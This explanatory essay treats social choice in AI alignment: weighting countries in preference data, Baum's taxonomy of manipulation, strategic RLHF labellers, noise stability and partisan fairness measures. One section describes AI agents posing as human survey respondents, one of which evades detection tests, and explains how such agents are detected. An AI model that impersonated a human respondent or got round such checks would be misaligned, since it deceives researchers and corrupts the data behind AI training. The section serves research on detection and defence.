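The EU's treaties require degressive proportionality in the European Parliament, where Germany has 96 seats and Malta has six. The Electoral College is also degressive, because each state gets two electors for its senators.

Opponents of equal votes for states argue that citizens should count equally wherever they live. California has 69 times as many people per senator as Wyoming, and the 26 smallest states hold a majority of the Senate with about 18 per cent of the states' population. Penrose's rule cannot justify equal votes, since it would give California eight times as many votes as Wyoming. Extra weight for small states also helps a minority only if its members live in them, so a religious minority spread across California, Texas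 and Florida gains nothing. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court required states to base both chambers of their own legislatures on population. The US Senate is exempt because the Constitution gives states equal votes there.

The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on laws, now counts both countries and people. Most decisions need the support of 55 per cent of member countries, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The 15 smallest countries cannot pass a law by themselves because they have only about 14 per cent of the EU's people. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 per cent, but they need a fourth country to block a law.

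The 65 per cent threshold protects existing law and is separate from the balance between countries. Barberà and Jackson show that if supporters of the status quo care γ times as much as supporters of change, the best threshold is γ/(γ + 1) of the total weight. A 65 per cent threshold is therefore best if γ is about 1.86. The designer of an AI system could use the same formula to decide how much support a change to an existing default should need.

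### Sample sizes as weights

In AI training, a country's weight often depends on how much feedback it supplies. In standard RLHF, a country that supplies half the comparisons has half the weight. In OpenAI's 2025 consultation, about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 per cent of the world's people.

Researchers face the same problem when they test models. *PALMs* (2026), a project that trains models to reflect particular populations, includes a test of cultural norms with very different numbers of questions for five countries. The table shows each country's weight if every question counted equally, and under three other rules based on approximate 2024 populations.

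| Country | Questions | Every question equal | Every country equal | Square root | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,169 | 56% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Italy | 459 | 22% | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| France | 329 | 16% | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| Brazil | 78 | 4% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| India | 59 | 3% | 20% | 44% | 68% |

*PALMs* weights countries equally so that the larger sets of questions do not dominate the average. If a developer weighted people's preferences in the same way, the choice of weights could change the result. Suppose 60 per cent of people in India prefer answer X, and 40 per cent do in each of the other countries. X's weighted share is 41 per cent if every question counts equally, 44 per cent if every country does, 49 per cent under square-root weights and 54 per cent under population weights. Each of these is still a pooled count, but a weighted one. If each country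 reported only a verdict, India would decide every question under population weights, as country A does.

Changing the weights does not make a small sample more precise. A score based on 59 questions has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, compared with 3 points for one based on 1,169. If India's score made up 68 per cent of the total, most of that uncertainty would carry over into the result. A developer should therefore collect enough judgements from every group first and choose the weights separately.

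In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) studied the preferences of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, then estimated a baseline score for each AI model and how far each group's opinion departed from it. To get an overall score, they averaged these departures using census shares as weights, scaled the result and added it to the baseline. Oversampling a group therefore makes its estimate more precise without giving it more influence on the overall score.

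A developer who knows little about the participants cannot make this correction. The French government's compar:IA website asks visitors to compare two unnamed models' answers, and by February 2026 it had collected over 250,000 votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that about 89 per cent of the site's data are in French, compared with 1.5 per cent of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used dataset. The site helps correct the shortage of French feedback, but visitors do not need an account, so its operators have little information for weighting the votes by age or region. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and Termignon and colleagues caution that its rankings depend on who chooses to take part.

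With synthetic data, a country's weight in training need not depend on how many of its people answered a survey. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from a survey of 92 countries into about 500,000 artificial preference examples for 20 of them. Training on these examples reduced models' errors in matching countries' cultural profiles by up to 27.7 per cent compared with strong alternatives. A developer can generate as many examples as needed for each country, but must then choose each country's share of the training data when training one model for all of them.

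### How the choice of participants changes the preferred model

PRISM, an early dataset built to study this question, covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about personal values or controversial subjects. Participants saw responses from up to four models to their opening message and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 100.

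*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compared the overall ranking of the models with rankings from particular regions. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. These are the largest shifts among many comparisons, so some of the movement is probably chance. In the same study, even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, and the models' rankings changed with the topic.

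The researchers then tested who benefits when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of US participants, picked each group's highest-rated model and measured how well it suited other people. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole US sample less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the whole sample better on average but suited non-white participants worse, so a designer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. The most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a US participant's top choice among the responses shown.

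PRISM's models are long out of date, and its participants were English-speaking online workers, with the United States and the United Kingdom overrepresented. Petrova and colleagues' larger study used 28 newer models and found that rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in opinion could move them several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

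Participants can choose only among the responses they are offered, however carefully a developer weights their choices. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose among four responses, three of them written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four responses from one model contained none that favoured tradition, or none that put economic and physical security first.

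Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values made the missing views much more common. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. If a developer offers only secular answers, giving a religious country more weight changes which secular answer wins but cannot add a religious one.

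## Testing each design against manipulation

A designer who draws groups can favour a value bloc, but other people can also attack the count after the designer has fixed the rules. Baum sorts manipulations by the decision they affect and by whether they happen during design, when someone settles how the system will count, or implementation, when the system collects and combines people's values. He gives an example for every combination of decision and stage except one.

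| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | Not applicable |

Some of Baum's examples are extreme because he has in mind very powerful future systems, which states might go to great lengths to influence. He also lists milder methods, such as telling opponents the wrong day to vote or refusing employees time off for an election. Outsiders can interfere with a design by hacking the system or deceiving the people who build it.

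Baum's definition of manipulation covers good actions as well as bad ones. It includes teaching ethics, which changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who had standing. He suggests judging a manipulation by whether the existing social choice process supports it, whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether it is good according to an independent ethical theory. The independent theory is needed because the other tests can miss terrible acts. If only living people have standing, everyone with standing is still counted after opponents are killed, and an authoritarian country may have no social choice process that forbids the killing.

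### Switching groups

Baum leaves the last cell empty because he treats any change to how votes are tabulated as a change of design, even if a hacker makes it during the count. This reasoning does not cover people who change groups without altering the rule.

In Map C, the five groups have 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2 X-supporters, and Y wins three groups to two. If two X-supporters move from the first group to the third, X has four of the third group's seven members and wins three groups to two. The same 25 people take part with the same preferences, which they report honestly, and the designer's boundaries and rule have not changed. The movers have manipulated aggregation during implementation, so Baum's empty cell needs an entry for any grouped count in which people can choose their group.

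In 1854, Congress let the settlers of the Kansas Territory decide whether to allow slavery. Opponents and supporters of slavery then both organised migration there on a large scale to win the vote.

Moving house is expensive, but a user of an AI system may be able to change groups in a few clicks, for example by claiming to live in another country. With opinion clusters, people can change groups by changing their answers to unrelated questions. In the earlier five-cluster example, Y won three clusters, including cluster T by two people to one. If two X-supporters from the largest cluster answered questions about writing style as T's members do, T would have three X-supporters and two Y-supporters, and X would win overall. Neither person would have lied about X or Y. Baum could classify false answers and false addresses as manipulations of measurement, but that reply does not cover people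 who really move.

Participants in a pooled count have no groups to switch, but they can still affect the aggregation if their influence depends on what they do. In standard RLHF, someone who supplies more comparisons has more influence. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a subtler method, "strategic prompting", on websites that rank AI models by visitors' votes. People submit many prompts that suit one model. Each vote can agree with what most people would prefer on that prompt, but the ranking still shifts because those prompts make up more of the data. Baum's empty cell is therefore right only for a pool in which each person's weight and the set of questions are fixed.

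A designer can prevent most switching by recording everyone's group before announcing the disputed question, or by assigning groups at random.

### A biased designer

Grouping gives a biased designer many more results to choose from. Y wins in 3.5 per cent of the ways to divide the 25 people into five groups of five, and the designer can pick one of these without excluding anyone or asking people different questions. To make Y win a pooled count, the designer would have to exclude at least six of the 15 X-supporters, give some people extra weight, or change how people answer. Excluding people is harder to defend than choosing between plausible boundaries.

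Pooling protects less against manipulation when there are more than two options. If the options are X, Y and the compromise Z, a designer can change the winner by using the Copeland voting rule instead of Borda or by leaving Y off the list, and each choice is defensible. The designer can also decide which responses people see. For example, language models offered people in five countries largely secular answers.

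Baum compares a system designed to produce a particular result to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate. People who support social choice without examining the design make such manipulation easier. He also expects companies that maximise shareholder value to produce heavily biased designs, so keeping the state out would not solve the problem.

### Participants who misreport

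With two options and fixed groups, reporting honestly is always a participant's best choice. Someone who prefers X can never help X by reporting Y, whether reports are counted in a single pool or by group.

This changes when there are more options. A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers rules that accept any set of individual rankings and pick one winner, where at least three options can win. It shows that the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships. The theorem applies to both pooled and grouped counts, because a grouped count also turns individual rankings into one winner. The two designs can differ in how many people have to lie to change the result.

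In the example with three options, 15 people rank them X, Z, Y and 10 rank them Z, Y, X. The compromise, Z, beats X by 0.70 to 0.60 in a pooled Borda count. If six of the 15 X supporters falsely rank Z last, Z's score falls to 0.58 and X wins. Voting researchers call this tactic "burying" a rival.

Suppose the same people instead form five groups with 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 X-supporters (Map D). Each group uses the Borda count and casts one vote for its winner. If everyone is honest, X wins the first two groups and Z wins the other three. Two X-supporters in the third group can make X win that group, and therefore the overall vote, by ranking Z last. Changing the result to X in the single pool takes six people.

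### Strategic annotators in RLHF

Developers usually assume that the people who compare responses for AI training, called annotators or labellers, answer honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that the Borda count implicit in standard RLHF can give them a reason to answer dishonestly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under methods designed for people with different preferences.

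One of their examples has two labellers and two responses that differ in two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response a scores ½ on each feature, while response b scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. The first labeller values only detail, and the second values only warmth.

| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller, honest | ½ | ¾ |
| Second labeller | ½ | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | ¾ |
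| First labeller, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | ¾ |
| Total with the false report | ½ | ¾ |

The method adds up the values it estimates from people's comparisons, so it picks *a* if both labellers are honest. The first labeller doesn't care about warmth, but she can get *b* by pretending to dislike it. This raises her value from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second labeller's from ½ to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k labellers, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that removes every incentive to lie, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. With 100 labellers, that is 1 per cent. Such a method has to follow one labeller or choose between two fixed responses, so it does badly if everyone else disagrees with that labeller or if people want neither response. Like the bounds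 on distortion, the 1/k figure is a worst case.

Their alternative is to make lying nearly useless. The developer estimates how much each labeller values each feature, then takes the median for each feature instead of the average. If five people's values for detail are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last person claims 100, the average jumps to 22 but the median is still 3. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians.

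The possible gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the gain. As the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, the result approaches the best one for the whole population. These guarantees assume that a response's value is a weighted sum of its features and that the AI system can vary each feature independently. They also require each person's comparisons to cover the full range of possible behaviour, so the method would not suit a dataset with one comparison per person.

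Other researchers suggest changing the rule or the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists three kinds of defence:

- using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as those that always pick an option that beats every other one head to head
- modelling people's differences explicitly, so that an attacker cannot exploit a single average
- asking for richer feedback than a choice between two responses.

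*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to handle feedback from ordinary, unvetted users. The developer shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This can filter out careless or random feedback. But the developer sets the standard for "better", so on a disputed moral question the filter could also give less weight to people with unusual values.

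On public leaderboards, operators can look for voters whose choices always help the same model, since honest votes should sometimes help a model and sometimes hurt it. They can also stop visitors from skipping through comparisons to vote only on those that involve a chosen model. *Leaderboard Hacking* cautions that manipulation is still hard to detect if a group shares the work or each person lies only some of the time.

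These studies show what strategic annotators could do and how a developer might limit it, but not how many annotators actually lie. A paid worker with no stake in a model's values has little reason to lie, but a public vote on how a national AI system should treat abortion or religion would attract people who have a stake in the result.

### Targeted persuasion

Persuasion changes what people want, so people can report their values honestly and still produce the result the persuader wanted. Baum regards open argument as a healthy part of social choice. He is more critical of disinformation and propaganda, partly because they favour whoever has the most money.

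In a pool of 15 X-supporters and 10 Y-supporters, a persuader working for Y has to change three minds. In Map D, the persuader has to change only one, because if one X-supporter in the third group switches sides, that group goes from 3–2 for X to 3–2 for Y, and Y wins overall. Maps A and B also require three changes, which is the most that any division of these people into five groups of five can require.

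A grouped count can be harder to manipulate than a pooled one when the pool is almost tied. Suppose 25 people are divided into five groups of five, and X leads by 13 to 12, with 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0 supporters in the groups. Changing one vote reverses the pooled result, but reversing the grouped result takes two. A fair comparison therefore has to cover many possible splits. If all 25 people vote by coin toss, an attacker who can change any one vote can reverse the pooled result 31 per cent of the time and the grouped result 59 per cent of the time.

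This is an instance of a general result in Heilman's *Designing Stable Elections* (2021), which considers an attacker who sees all the votes and can change a fixed number of them. Among rules for two options that let each option win in the same number of combinations of votes, majority rule has the fewest combinations in which the attacker can reverse the result.

US presidential elections have mostly fit this pattern. The table compares Heilman's figures for how many votes would have had to switch sides to change the outcome with half the popular-vote lead, which is roughly the number needed under a single national count.

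| Election | Changes needed in a national count | Changes sufficient in the Electoral College | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | about 1,000 | 8,416 | Five states |
| 1884 | about 30,000 | 575 | New York |
| 1916 | about 300,000 | 1,887 | California |
| 1976 | about 850,000 | 12,791 | Ohio and Mississippi |
| 2004 | about 1.5 million | 59,301 | Ohio |

In 1880, the national vote was so close (historians disagree about the exact margin) that the Electoral College result was harder to reverse. In the other four elections, the Electoral College result was at least 25 times easier to reverse than the national vote.

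Heilman used the final results to work out where votes would have had to change. A campaign has to guess this beforehand, so some of its effort goes to states that turn out not to matter. Whoever runs an AI system may have an advantage if its records show which groups are closely divided. Publishing each group's margin while people can still change their answers would give everyone else the same information.

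### Random errors and the "majority is stablest" theorem

Votes can also change without anyone intending it, because people misread questions, click the wrong button or answer differently on another day. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved the "majority is stablest" theorem about errors like these. In a large population, none of the rules it covers preserves the original result noticeably more often than majority rule does.

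The theorem has several conditions:

- There are two options, and people choose between them independently, as if by tossing fair coins.
- The rule is balanced, meaning that each option is equally likely to win.
- No individual has more than a small influence on the result.
- Errors strike each vote independently and with the same probability.

Without balance, the most stable rule would be to pick X regardless of the votes. Without the limit on influence, a dictatorship would be more stable than majority rule, because only an error in the dictator's vote could change the result.

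To see how much grouping matters, let each vote have a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a new coin toss. Half of these tosses match the original vote, so about 0.5 per cent of votes actually change. The correlation ρ between a person's original vote and their final one is 0.99. In a large population, the chance that the majority changes is

arccos(ρ) / 180°

The formula gives the probability that the margins before and after the errors have opposite signs, treating them as two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ. When ρ is 0.99, the angle whose cosine is ρ is 8.1 degrees, so the probability is 8.1/180, or about 4.5 per cent.

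In a grouped count with large groups, each group's verdict changes 4.5 per cent of the time. The correlation between its original and final verdicts is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.045, or 0.91. If there are many groups of equal size and weight, we can use the formula again, with the groups as voters. The angle whose cosine is 0.91 is 24.5 degrees, so the overall result changes about 14 per cent of the time.

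| Design | Chance that the result changes |
|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 0.5% |
| Single pool | 4.5% |
| Five large groups | 7.7% |
| Many large groups | 14% |

Grouping many people this way makes a reversal about three times as likely, though the ratio depends on the error rate. For 51 states of equal size and extremely rare errors, Heilman gives a ratio of about 5.7. Simulations with the states' actual sizes gave one above 4.

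These percentages apply to near-ties, because people who choose by coin toss split almost evenly. If a million people split 52 to 48, errors in 0.5 per cent of votes would almost never reverse a pooled count. They could still reverse a grouped count if the deciding groups were nearly tied, as Florida was in 2000.

Mathematicians have conjectured but not proved that plurality is the most stable balanced rule for three or more options. In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) simulated elections with three options and replaced 1 per cent of people's rankings with random ones. The winner changed 6.6 per cent of the time under both plurality and the Borda count, 7.8 per cent under instant runoff, 9.6 per cent under ranked pairs and 11.7 per cent under Copeland.

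If one option beats every other head to head, ranked pairs and Copeland always pick it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests this kind of rule as a defence against strategic annotators. But a developer who gives up Borda for that reason may get a result that is more sensitive to ordinary mistakes. The better choice depends on whether participants are more likely to be careless or dishonest.

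### Fake and missing participants

An attacker can create fake participants, who have no values of their own, to add votes. Six fake Y-supporters reverse the result in the single pool, because Y then has 16 votes to X's 15. In a grouped count, the number of fakes needed depends on the map and on whether the attacker can choose their groups. The table also shows how many participants a persuader would have to win over.

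| Design | X-supporters in each group | Minds to change | Fakes needed if they can join any group | Fakes needed if all are in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | – | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Map A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | No number is enough |
| Map B | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Map D | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In Map A, an attacker who can reach only one group can add a million fakes and still lose by four groups to one. Limiting the damage to one group is the main security advantage of grouping, but it works only if no single group decides the result. In Map D, the third group does, so two fakes there are enough to change the result.

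Containment also requires fixed weights. If each group were weighted by its number of participants, adding 16 fake participants to one of Map A's groups would raise its weight to 21. The other four groups would have a combined weight of 20, so Y would win. A designer should therefore take populations from a census or another source that participants cannot inflate.

Weights can cause a similar problem in a pool. If a developer has recruited only a tenth as many people from one group as its population warrants, each recruit from that group may count as ten people. An attacker would then claim that the fake participants belong to that group.

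Attackers can also keep real participants out. Excluding six X-supporters reverses the pool's result, and excluding two from the third group reverses Map D's. A group with a fixed weight keeps that full weight even if many of its members cannot take part. But whoever controls participation inside the group controls all of its weight, so a government that silences its critics would also decide how their weight is used.

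Baum raises a historical version of the problem. The genocide of Indigenous peoples reduced their share of today's population, so a count of living people gives their values less weight. He notes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations. A grouped count could give them more weight than their present numbers would, though the designer would have to justify how much more.

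### AI systems that answer surveys

Fake participants used to be easy to spot because simple programs gave random or repetitive answers. AI agents, which can operate a web browser and fill in forms, are much more convincing. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed most existing checks to catch inattentive people, and that an agent that follows instructions well can pass them.

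Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built an agent that kept a consistent identity throughout a survey. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would have been enough because the candidates were nearly tied and the fakes only had to outweigh the people sampled, not the population they represent. In a sample of 1,000 people, 21 fakes would reverse a 51–49 split, and 201 would reverse a 60–40 split.

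Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a platform that verifies identities and tracks accounts over time. An attacker would need many accounts with believable histories. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

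*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026) provides better evidence on how common such agents are. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many agents and almost no people. These tests included typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The researchers then used the five tests on seven platforms and flagged any response that failed at least one.

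Of the people who took part in person, 2.4 per cent failed. Online, the share ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on a platform that recruits from Mechanical Turk, where developers have also found many of their annotators. Some who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. If every failed response came from an agent backing the same answer, 6 per cent could reverse a lead of about 6 percentage points among the remaining participants, and 41 per cent could reverse a lead of about 69 points.

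The flagged responses affected one of the survey's results. Their average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys was 2.47, compared with 1.04 for other responses. Removing them from the Mechanical Turk sample lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's.

Outside experts who did not know the tests built six agents, and all six failed. Another expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the researchers never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that nobody could make money this way, but someone who wants to change an AI system's values is not doing it for the $1. Submitting 201 fake responses would cost about $1,250, plus the effort of creating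 the accounts, which may be harder. The researchers found that platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent people from launching many agents at once.

Checking only the text of an answer is less reliable. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily recognised simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. A detector that combined several clues about behaviour across a survey was, on average, 14 percentage points more likely than the best existing detector to rank a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one.

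In the experiments behind *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents often admitted to being AI and refused surveys meant for humans. The study recommends some simple defences: telling participants not to use AI, asking whether they did, and recording keystrokes. Asking is enough to catch an honest agent, but a determined attacker would instruct the agent to lie. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly, because the one successful agent escaped detection by knowing them.

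Real people may also let AI write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. They did not necessarily all use AI, but if many did, a developer who trained a model on their answers would partly be teaching it the values of existing models, even if the developer counted each person only once.

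An attacker with fake accounts can most easily enter a pool that combines several platforms through the one with the weakest checks. A designer can confine the damage to countries with poor checks by recruiting each country's participants through a separate platform and fixing the countries' weights in advance. This protects the overall result best when several countries' verdicts would have to change to reverse it.

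Baum considers a future in which some AI systems have standing because they hold values of their own. Their owner could copy the software onto new hardware until the copies outnumbered everyone else. Checks for human participants would not help, since each copy would be entitled to take part. A grouped count could put all the copies in one group with a fixed weight, but someone would have to choose that weight. Baum adds that one successful attack could change the values of every identical copy, which might be a reason to deny them standing altogether.

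## Measuring partisan fairness

A grouped count can favour one side even if nobody attacks it and its designer means well. Baum's principle of partisan fairness rules out any such systematic advantage. The source he cites is a 2015 paper on American redistricting by Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee, which introduced a measure called the efficiency gap. Researchers have proposed several other measures, and two of them can give opposite results for the same map. Nearly all are made for two parties competing for seats, so the designer of an AI system has to adapt them.

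### Four standards

Let V be a party's share of the vote and S its share of the seats, and suppose that turnout is the same in every district. The simplest standard is proportionality, which requires S to equal V. The proportional gap, S − V, is positive if the party's share of the seats is larger than its share of the vote.

Partisan symmetry requires the map to treat both parties alike. If one party would win 70 per cent of the seats with 55 per cent of the vote, the other should also win 70 per cent with 55 per cent. Symmetry allows a large bonus for the winner, as long as either party could get it. Only one of the two results happens, so analysts have to estimate the other. They usually assume uniform swing, which means adding the same number of percentage points to a party's share in every district.

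The efficiency gap compares wasted votes. A losing side wastes all its votes in a district, and a winning side wastes those above half. If a party with share v wins a district, its opponents waste 1 − v and it wastes v − ½, a difference of 3/2 − 2v. If it loses, the difference is ½ − 2v. Averaging over all districts gives

efficiency gap = (S − ½) − 2(V − ½)

A positive gap means the other side wastes more votes. The gap is zero when S = 2V − ½, so each extra percentage point of the vote should bring two extra percentage points of seats.

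The mean-median difference is a party's share in its middle district minus its average share over all districts. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric*, a 2024 paper with that title, explains what the number means under uniform swing: it is how far the party can fall below half the vote and still win half the seats. A related measure, partisan bias, is the party's share of the seats above one half if the vote were tied. DeFord and Veomett (2024), in *Bounds and Bugs*, give the formula that redistricting software uses:

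partisan bias = ½ · (share of districts above the party's average − share below it)

The table applies these measures to answer X, which 15 of the 25 people support. Positive scores favour X.

| | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's share of each group | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60% | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0% | 100, 80, 40, 40, 40% |
| Groups won by X | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Proportional gap | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
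| Efficiency gap | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Mean-median difference | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Partisan bias | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

All four measures agree only on Map C, where the larger bloc loses. Map A gives X every group with 60 per cent of the vote, but it is perfectly symmetric because a uniform swing of 20 points would give Y every group with the same share.

### Why Map B gets opposite scores

Map B is exactly proportional, yet its efficiency gap favours Y and its mean-median difference favours X.

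The efficiency gap is negative because, under this standard, a bloc with 60 per cent of the vote should win 70 per cent of the groups, and X wins only 60 per cent. Every group in Map B is unanimous, so nobody votes for a losing answer, and the only wasted votes are those beyond what the winner needed. X wastes 2.5 votes in each of its three groups, a total of 7.5, while Y wastes a total of 5 in its two groups. X is at a disadvantage only if we accept that the larger bloc deserves a larger share of the groups than its share of the vote.

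The mean-median difference does not measure how many groups X won. X has 100 per cent support in the middle group and averages 60 per cent across all groups, so the difference is +0.4. Under uniform swing, X could fall to 10 per cent overall and still be level in the middle group. But that swing takes 50 points from every group, including the two where X has no supporters to lose. In fact, X needs at least nine supporters, or 36 per cent, to win three groups. The score correctly indicates that X could lose much of its support and stay ahead, but it greatly exaggerates how much.

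### Comparison with neutral maps

Another approach is to ask what a mapmaker with no interest in the result would probably have drawn. Analysts use a computer to draw thousands of maps that follow the legal rules, a collection they call an ensemble. They then apply the same past votes to every map and see where the real map's result falls in the range.

In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) built ensembles of district maps for Utah, Texas and North Carolina. Their program repeatedly merged neighbouring districts and split them again in a new place. It kept district populations within 1 per cent of equal and kept every district connected and reasonably compact. For each state, 100,000 steps produced more than 99,600 different maps.

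For the 25 people, all the ways of filling five equal groups can serve as a simple ensemble, because geography doesn't limit who can be grouped together. X usually wins three or four groups, so Map B's result is ordinary, while Maps A and C are unusual in opposite directions. But only 10 of the 3,268,760 arrangements make every group unanimous, as Map B does. An analyst who compared margins instead of groups won would find Map B far more suspicious than Map A or Map C, so the finding can depend on which measure the analyst chooses.

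An ensemble shows what is typical, which may still be lopsided. In Massachusetts, Republican voters are spread so evenly that it has been virtually impossible to draw a congressional district with a Republican majority. In an ensemble, nine Democratic seats out of nine would look normal, even though about a third of voters may prefer Republicans. Defenders can reply that the method is meant to separate the mapmaker's contribution from the effect of where people live. The result also depends on the rules the program follows and which election's votes it uses.

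### North Carolina in 2016

Republicans won 53.3 per cent of North Carolina's House vote in 2016 and 10 of its 13 seats, or 76.9 per cent. If we assume a two-party vote with equal turnout, the proportional gap is 23.6 percentage points and the efficiency gap is 20.3. Proportionality would have given Republicans 6.9 seats, and a zero efficiency gap 7.4. Stephanopoulos and McGhee had suggested looking more closely at any map with an efficiency gap of 8 per cent or more.

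DeFord and colleagues used the state's 2016 Senate election, in which Republicans won 53.02 per cent of the two-party vote, to study other possible maps. They report that people and computers can easily draw maps with anywhere from 7 to 10 Republican districts. The real result was at the top of that range. They use their ensembles to show which results are possible and make no claim about how likely each one is. David Lewis openly said he drew the map to help elect Republicans, which is clearer evidence of the mapmakers' purpose.

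The ensemble also contained many maps that gave Republicans 11 seats and had a nearly perfect mean-median score. A mapmaker who had to pass that test could therefore have produced a more lopsided delegation than the real one.

A federal district court struck the map down in 2018, relying partly on measures of partisan asymmetry. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling the following year in *Rucho v. Common Cause*. The majority held that judges have no workable constitutional standard for deciding how much partisan advantage is too much.

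### House maps from 2002 to 2024

Aybas and colleagues applied several measures to US House elections from 2002 to 2024, in states with at least eight districts. Their comparison of mapmakers covers 249 cases, each one state in one election year. When a race had no real contest between a Democrat and a Republican, the researchers estimated the parties' support from other House elections in the same district or, failing that, from presidential results.

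The table gives the average scores in percentage points. Positive scores favour Republicans.

| Who drew the map | Cases | Proportional gap | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic legislature | 49 | −14.4 | −4.8 |
| Republican legislature | 91 | +14.3 | +10.6 |
| Divided government or non-partisan body | 69 | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Court | 40 | +2.3 | +4.6 |

Measured against proportionality, the two parties' legislatures favoured their own side almost equally. Measured by the efficiency gap, the Republican advantage was more than twice the Democratic one. The researchers explain the difference with a simple identity:

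efficiency gap = proportional gap + (½ − V)

The last term is the winner's bonus. The figures imply that Democrats averaged about 59.6 per cent of the vote in states where they drew the map, while Republicans averaged about 53.7 per cent in theirs. The efficiency gap therefore subtracts 9.6 points from the Democrats' extra seats and only 3.7 points from the Republicans'. The data cannot settle whether a party with a big lead deserves a big bonus. Someone who thinks it does will see the Republican maps as worse, while someone who prefers proportionality will see little difference.

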